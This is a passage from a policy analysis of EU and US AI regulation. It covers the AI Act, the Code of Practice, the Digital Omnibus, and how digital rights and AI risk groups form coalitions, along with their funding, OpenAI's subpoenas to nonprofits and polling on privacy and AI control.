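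That summer, FLI also proposed in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) that developers check how their business customers intended to use a model and whether they kept to that use. The checks would cover companies that build products on the model, not individual chatbot users, and would go no further than "necessary and proportionate". The legislators left out these checks and FLI's proposal for compulsory assessment by an outside body, but FLI did get the new EU AI Office it wanted.

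The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed tiered duties, with the heaviest for about ten providers of the most capable models. It treated the computing power used in training as a rough measure of capability until a better one could be found. Google objected to that measure in its *Non-paper AIA tiered approach* (2023), arguing that any extra tier should depend on what a model can do in tests and that voluntary codes should settle the details.

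In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which companies build products. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on such models, reported that civil society groups "across the ideological spectrum" wanted the rules, and named FLI, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society.

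The final Act sets two tiers of binding duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these documentation duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The threshold resembles The Future Society's proposal, and the details are left to a voluntary code, as Google wanted.

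The Future Society was far happier with the Act than Access Now was. In January 2024, The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged governments to approve the law and praised both its bans and its duties for developers. It did not mention the exceptions for police and migration authorities.

### One hiring tool under both parts of the law

The example of the invented retail chain, whose AI model recommended fewer women than men for interviews, shows how the two parts work together. Suppose a software firm builds the hiring tool on another company's large model and sells the tool to the chain.

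Under the EU's AI Act, hiring is a high-risk use, so a firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model must examine its data for bias, keep records and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. A retail chain that uses the tool must assign someone competent to oversee it, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and explain its decisions if they ask. The chain doesn't have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights because it is a private retailer. The model's developer must give the firm documentation on what the model can and can't do.

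If a large model marks down applicants for career breaks, every hiring tool built on it may do the same. The firm that builds a tool can find the problem and try to correct it in its own product, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. The high-risk rules don't require the developer to look for the problem. It has to look only if discrimination counts as a systemic risk, and whether it does became the main dispute between rights groups and the drafters of the Code of Practice.

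### Does the Code make developers assess risks to rights?

The Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

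In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional by moving them from the list that every developer must assess to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights.

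Some AI risk campaigners took the same side. The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, signed a protest to the Commission with ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's group 5Rights and others. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they complained that a developer could choose not to select discrimination as a risk. An outside assessor would then have no reason to examine it, and a firm that built a hiring tool on the developer's model might learn nothing about the risk. They also objected to the lower status of risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

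According to the protest, the experts had given three reasons for the change. They said companies could comply more easily if the Code followed their existing safety frameworks, and that risks to rights show up more clearly in a finished product than in a model. They also argued that a systemic risk has to result from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

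The argument from existing frameworks is weak because, as the signatories pointed out, Meta's and Google's frameworks leave out bias and discrimination, so a Code modelled on them would too. The argument from the definition is stronger than the signatories acknowledged. The Act lists fundamental rights, but it also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, old model can mark down job applicants for career breaks as well as a new one can. Reading everyone's messages and ranking them by political opinion is much harder for a small model, so mass surveillance fits the definition better than biased hiring does.

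The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must list candidates from several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

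Developers therefore have to consider rights, but they don't always have to assess them in depth. The hiring model's developer could list discrimination as a possible risk, conclude that it isn't specific to advanced models, and assess it no further, which it couldn't do with biological weapons. The AI Office could challenge the conclusion about discrimination, but it would have to argue about the definition again.

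Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the drafters had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and the companies had won important concessions, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the Code a significant step but criticised the closed-door talks with industry. The AI risk organisations had less to complain about, since the Code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers they mention most.

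### The simplification package

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and several data protection rules. It wanted to reduce the burden on companies and give them more legal certainty without weakening safeguards, and to fix problems in applying the Act. One problem was that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to meet the high-risk duties. That is a fair reason for some delay, since a small firm can't easily comply with a general duty to prevent bias before anyone has agreed how to measure it.

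Digital rights groups had tried to stop the package before the Commission published it. On 13 November, 127 organisations signed a letter warning of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history, according to ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025). A later copy of the letter, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), has 133 signatories, including Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF, Privacy International and several trade unions. The signatories argued that the EU should give companies guidance and tools to help them comply, instead of changing the law.

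FLI, The Future Society and PauseAI are not on the list, although FLI had signed the 2021 statement and The Future Society had signed the protest about the Code eight months earlier. Their absence does not mean they supported the package, and the organisers may not have asked them to sign. But they had less at stake, because the package delayed the high-risk duties and left the duties on developers of general-purpose models in force.

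The signatories also feared that companies could secretly exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. This was slightly misleading, because the 2024 Act already let a developer decide that its system was not high-risk, as AlgorithmWatch had complained. The reported proposal would have removed the public database entry that revealed the decision. The final law reduces what the developer has to register, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, so campaigners seem to have saved part of the register.

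The changes to the AI Act became law on 27 July 2026. According to the European Outdoor Group's *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026), high-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the conditions on searching recorded footage for faces, so until the end of 2027 police who do this have to follow only national law and the EU's older data protection rules. The ban on live face scanning has applied since February 2025.

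The amendments loosened parts of the Act but also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The groups that had protested about the Code wanted developers to assess the risks of such material, and they got a prohibition as well.

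European law normally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, but a company needs that data to find out whether a hiring tool rejects too many Roma applicants. The amendments also widen an exception to this ban for detecting bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Campaigners against discrimination need that exception, while privacy campaigners would worry about a new file on people's ethnic origin and who else might use it.

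The Commission proposed its changes to data protection law separately. It wanted to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent, and to narrow the definition of "personal data". If Ruth Alvarez, the invented pharmacist, lived in Toledo, Spain, the data broker's file on her phone's movements would normally count as personal data today, even without her name. Under the proposal, it would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying her, even if the next buyer could identify her.

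As a recent example of the danger, the groups that signed the November letter cited an investigation into commercially traded location data that exposed EU officials' home addresses and people's visits to clinics and places of worship. The Commission could reply that a company does little harm by holding data if it can't identify anyone from it, but this is less reassuring when the company can sell the data to someone who can.

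### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 for models released after the duties began, and can do so for older models from August 2027, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The office can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

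The two campaigns' parts of the Act therefore become enforceable at different times. A regulator can already punish a developer that fails to assess whether its new model helps with biological weapons. A woman rejected by a hiring tool because of a career break must wait until December 2027 for most of the Act's protection, although she can already use older discrimination and data protection laws. Without the amendments, both parts would have become enforceable in the same month.

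### Red lines and treaties beyond the EU

AI risk organisations have borrowed the rights campaigners' idea of banning some uses of AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign. Its examples include AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons, as well as social scoring and mass surveillance, which EDRi and Access Now have opposed for years.

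More than 90 organisations had signed by July 2026, including the Center for AI Safety, Encode and PauseAI. A few signatories are closer to digital rights, such as the Center for Digital Democracy and the African group Paradigm Initiative. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's former director, signed as an individual. EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International had not signed. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six dangers came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Mass surveillance was not among them, so governments that negotiate from these six could leave out a ban on it, the prohibition digital rights groups want most.

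The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Twenty-four governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, welcomed the treaty in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). It obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it contains no list of banned uses, exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Campaigners who want red lines would have to persuade states to add them.

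In Britain, organisations that had been on opposite sides in 2023 signed the call for red lines. They included Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the letter criticising the Bletchley summit, and the London think tank Demos. Signing committed them to fairly little, because the organisers don't endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

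## How joint coalitions form and what they cost

Digital rights and AI risk organisations cooperate mostly by signing the same letters. Signing takes a little staff time and commits a group only to what the letter asks for, so organisations that disagree about nearly everything else can sign the same one. Inferring an alliance from shared signatures, or hostility from a missing one, is therefore risky.

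### From a draft to 133 names

One or two groups, called convenors, usually draft a sign-on letter and show it to a few close partners, who cut what they can't accept. The convenors then send the text to many more groups with a deadline, and most of these can only sign or decline. Many need approval from a director or a lawyer before signing, so each extra demand in the letter tends to lose some signatories.

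Suppose a convenor drafts three demands: judges must approve government purchases of personal data, FBI agents must get a warrant before searching the Section 702 database for an American, and no agency may use AI to rank protesters. One partner's members disagree about the warrant rule. Another partner thinks the AI rule is too vague to defend in a meeting with a senator. The convenor drops both demands, both partners sign, and the public sees them united behind the remaining demand, that judges approve data purchases.

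The March 2026 letter on Section 702 was similarly narrow. In Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), the 133 signatories asked Congress only to close the data broker loophole. They did not ask for a warrant rule for database searches, which the ACLU and several other signatories had wanted for years. A smaller coalition of 14 groups asked for both in a letter that Rocco announced for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*.

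The March convenors were also short of time. According to Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson had just announced plans to push a renewal through the House the following week. In a week, more than a hundred groups can agree on one sentence but not on a shared programme. Vague wording also makes agreement easier. The signatories warned that AI could make the loophole "catastrophic to the right to privacy", which a privacy lawyer and someone worried about human extinction can both sign while meaning different things by "catastrophic".

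Groups can work together on one bill and oppose each other on another. In December 2025, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, signed a letter on Section 702 alongside EFF, the ACLU and EPIC (Brennan Center for Justice, 2025). Seven weeks later it organised *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter in favour of temporarily overriding state AI laws, a step EFF and EPIC oppose. The group wants less government power in both cases, over people's data in the first and over companies in the second.

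Convenors also have to choose between making more demands and recruiting groups with more varied politics. In November 2026, 80 groups sent Democratic leaders an agenda that went well beyond Section 702, to location data, immigration enforcement and data brokers, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). They condemned the Trump administration's "unprecedented assault on privacy", which a conservative ally would have found hard to sign. The other November letter, on the defence bill, went to both parties' leaders and asked for much less.

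### Who signed what

Of the documents compared here, the People's AI Action Plan covers the widest range of causes and is the least specific about policy. Its members include nurses' and writers' unions, climate groups and groups from several other movements that object to the power of large technology companies. No AI risk organisation is a member. The AI Now Institute lists the plan's four aims as public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. The plan leaves concrete policies to its members' own work.

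The table compares the Plan with six other documents. The SB 53 column uses the list in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The column for the November letter on Section 702 is incomplete because Demand Progress and Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* list fewer than half of the letter's 27 signatories. A question mark in that column means only that neither source lists the group.

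| Organisation | People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | SB 53 supporters, Sept 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Section 702, March 2026 | Preemption, June 2026 | Senate letter, Sept 2026 | Section 702, Nov 2026 (full list missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| ACLU | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| EPIC | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | ? |
| CDT | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
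| Access Now | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | ? |
| Fight for the Future | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Demand Progress | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Public Knowledge | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | ? |
| Common Cause | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Economic Security Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | ? |
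| Future of Life Institute | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | ? |
| Encode | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | ? |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| ARI | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | ? |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | ? |
| PauseAI | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | ? |

The table counts sister organisations as one. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so many groups run a second organisation that can lobby freely. For example, the Demand Progress Education Fund joined the Plan and the Declaration, and Demand Progress Action signed the preemption and Senate letters.

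AI risk organisations also joined the surveillance campaign, though news reports on the March letter mostly named civil liberties and progressive groups. The full list of signatories includes the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, alongside the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and Access Now. Demand Progress named eight signatories in its announcement, including FLI.

Support went mostly from AI risk groups to digital rights campaigns. EFF, the ACLU, EPIC and CDT are missing from all three documents that deal with the dangers of very advanced AI: the list of SB 53's supporters, the Declaration and the September letter. FLI already counts state surveillance among the dangers of AI, so it could sign the March letter without changing its message. The four digital rights groups may have stayed away because signing a warning of "plausibly existential risks" would mean endorsing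 a claim that many of their allies have criticised for years.

A group's absence from the June column is weak evidence that it disagreed. EFF, EPIC and ARI all campaigned against preemption but did not sign. EFF had already sent Congress its own letter urging lawmakers not to override stronger state AI laws. FLI and Encode did not sign in June either, but in September they asked the Senate for nearly what the June signatories had wanted, a federal floor that states could build on (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

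Most of the groups that connect the two fields are not among the best known in either. Demand Progress appears on every list except SB 53's. Common Cause, which usually campaigns on elections and government ethics, appears on four. By contrast, the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder attacked FLI's pause letter in 2023, joined the People's AI Action Plan but none of the five later documents with full lists.

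### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) most ambitious attempt at a joint platform, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), grew out of a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. It contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and companies' responsibility. FLI signed the preamble alone. The other signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so each can privately discount the ones it dislikes.

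Two of the principles are about privacy. One would give people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including in "AI training sets, and derived inferences". Ruth Alvarez, the invented pharmacist in Toledo, could make a company delete her location history and its guess that she has cancer. Deleting data from a training set is harder, because a finished model may still reproduce what it learned from the deleted text unless the developer retrains it. The other principle would forbid AI from exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states.

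A separate clause protects free speech and association, but the text does not mention government surveillance, warrants, encryption or anonymity, which EFF and EPIC would look for first. The privacy clauses mostly concern what companies do with data. Congress could enact both, and the FBI could keep searching Americans' messages without a warrant.

Some other principles could reduce privacy. AI systems that work as therapists or doctors would have to fulfil those professions' duties, "including mandated reporting". In many American states a therapist who suspects child abuse must tell the authorities, so a therapy chatbot would have to watch for signs of abuse and report its users. The Declaration would also stop companies from using emotional attachment to exploit children, but it doesn't explain how a company should find out who is a child. A legislator could require age verification and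 claim to be following the Declaration.

It drew a wide range of supporters, which Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called striking at a time of deep polarisation, Dawn reported. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers all endorsed it. Two privacy advocates signed as individuals: Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, and Marc Rotenberg, who used to run EPIC. Several employees of the Center for AI Safety and one from ARI also signed, though neither organisation did.

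The list of organisations is less impressive than its length suggests. It includes a sizeable group of small businesses, a Christian school and a travel site, and names some endorsers twice. Even serious institutions attached conditions to their support. In a note beside its name, the Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration", according to the Future of Life Institute. Those are among the provisions that companies would fight hardest.

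This breadth creates problems for both fields. The first organisation on the list is the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has promoted age verification laws, which EFF opposes. FLI's main goal is to stop superintelligence, but that is now one of 33 demands. A senator could vote for labels on chatbots and claim to support the Declaration without affecting the race to build superintelligence.

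### Threats, opponents and party politics

In a 2003 study of six decades of protest on American campuses, the sociologist Nella Van Dyke found that local threats tended to unite groups within one movement, while coalitions across movements were more likely when a larger threat affected several constituencies. Organisations that worked on many issues also made such coalitions easier. Both findings fit the lists above fairly well. Preemption threatened privacy law, child safety law and frontier AI law at once, and the most frequent signatory, Demand Progress, works on all three.

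The same research suggests that these coalitions may not last. Suzanne Staggenborg studied the American abortion rights movement in the 1980s and found that groups cooperated when they faced an exceptional danger or opportunity, then quarrelled over ideology and resources once it had passed. Congress has kept returning to Section 702 and preemption, so the AI coalitions have not yet had to hold together through a year without either fight.

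Groups with different programmes can form a coalition against a shared opponent. In September 2025, groups that had spent years working on the harms of social media asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 53, in a letter published by Encode (2025). They argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media began, and that the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. This argument gave them a reason to support a law on catastrophic risk without claiming expertise in biological weapons.

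Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist, found in 2020 that congressional committees were more likely to consider bills backed by a diverse range of interests, while the number of backers made little difference. If that holds for AI, one letter from EFF, FLI and a police reform group may achieve more than a list of 133 mostly progressive organisations. But Lorenz studied committee consideration, and diverse backing might not get a bill through a final vote.

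Party identity makes it hard to keep a coalition politically diverse. The March letter's signatories included several branches of Indivisible, a network founded to resist Trump, and No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against technology companies' contracts with Israel. FLI needs Republican votes for limits on superintelligence, and a hostile Republican aide could use that list to portray it as part of the left. When privacy groups join a document that Bannon has endorsed, some of their donors and members will object to the association with him even if they like the text.

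### Where the money comes from

The two fields draw on largely separate donors. The biggest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Work on AI's effects on society relies more on older foundations. In October 2025 ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work.

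Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, is active in both fields. It is one of Humanity AI's ten members and is on the Senate's list of SB 53's supporters, and its chief executive and two colleagues endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Funders like this can pay for meetings where the two sides get to know each other, which matters because people tend to send draft letters to colleagues they already trust.

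Separate donors reduce direct competition for grants but leave the two sides with very different publicity budgets. Around the time it published the Declaration, FLI began an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). A small privacy group that joins a coalition with FLI reaches more people but will struggle to shape the message.

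Money connected with AI companies causes more suspicion. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group led by ARI's Brad Carson and a former Republican congressman. None of this shows that Anthropic controls anyone's positions, and FLI wants a ban on superintelligence that would badly hurt Anthropic's business. But a campaigner who thinks AI safety rules mainly protect the leading companies will find these links hard to ignore. Digital rights groups have faced similar questions, since CDT has long accepted donations from large technology companies.

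The sums may soon get much larger. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that the foundation had become the largest nonprofit in the United States, with roughly $130 billion in assets, and remained closely tied to OpenAI. If it gave away 5% a year, it would spend $6.5 billion, or 65 times Humanity AI's planned yearly average. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a grantee that campaigned for stricter rules on the company could reduce its own funder's assets.

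### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It issued them in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its structure. The recipients included Encode, the watchdog group The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that funds many causes.

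Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for the organisation and one for himself (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Encode, which had three full-time employees, was then campaigning for SB 53 in California. Staff at Encode and The Midas Project said OpenAI had demanded private communications about the bill and information about their contacts and funders, especially Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this the most stressful period of his professional life in a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

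Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that the company wanted to find out whether its critics had ties to competitors. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, a California transparency bill, and that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, The Decoder reported. Part of this is reasonable, because it could matter to the case if Musk was secretly paying for a supposedly independent campaign against OpenAI. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about the bill to find that out.

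Such demands particularly endanger coalitions, which depend on private drafts and frank e-mails. A subpoena to one member can expose what every partner wrote, including groups with no part in the lawsuit, and a small privacy organisation might hesitate to send Encode comments on the next bill. Digital rights lawyers have a long-standing answer in a 1958 Supreme Court ruling that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because exposure would discourage people from joining. OpenAI is a private company, not a state, but it relied on a court's power to enforce its demands, so the recipients could raise a similar objection.

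The episode exposed AI risk groups directly to a problem that privacy campaigners usually describe on behalf of others. It did not create a joint campaign by itself. The known recipients had mostly criticised OpenAI's restructuring or its safety practices rather than its use of personal data.

### What voters say about privacy and control

Alongside the Declaration, FLI published a poll that put privacy and control of AI in the same question. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19–20 February 2026 and asked them to choose between two visions. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships are protected, "privacy rights are strong", and companies answer for harms. In the second, progress moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred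 the first by 80% to 10%, with support from 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters, according to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

This result is decent evidence that a combined message doesn't repel voters of either party. It can't show what privacy added, because respondents who cared only about children would have chosen the same answer as those who feared superintelligence. The second option also sounds rather careless, and few people would choose it over a list of six good things.

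When the poll asked more directly about catastrophic risk, 69% agreed that developers should not build superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that they can do so safely, and 9% disagreed. But people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and this one had no stated drawback. FLI's summary gives no separate figure for data rights, so readers can't compare the two concerns. Because the pollsters weighted some answers much more heavily than others, the margin of error was 4.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 435 people.

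Other polls cover only one side of the question or were reported in too little detail to judge. The 80% figure in the March letter comes from a YouGov question on whether the government should "obtain warrants before purchasing location information, internet records, and other sensitive data" from brokers. The signatories gave no sample size, and the question didn't mention AI. In April a lawyer from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited polling in which 89% of Americans felt they were giving up too much privacy for technology companies' convenience and profit, 71% saw AI as a threat to jobs, and 69% saw it as a risk to democracy and elections. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) reported these figures, none of which concerns catastrophe, without the questions or the sample.

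To test whether a joint message works, a pollster could divide voters at random into four groups. One would read a privacy argument for an AI audit law, another an argument based on catastrophic risk, a third both, and the last neither. If the third group supported the law no more than the first, the AI risk argument would have added nothing for those voters. If the third group supported it less, combining the two arguments would have reduced support.

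Votes on real measures are better evidence than either kind of poll, and some have been held on surveillance. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 several American cities voted to remove Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, or to require public approval before installing them. These votes are good evidence of the appeal of local privacy campaigns, but because they concerned cameras on the voters' own streets, they give little indication of how the same people would vote on a measure about frontier AI models.
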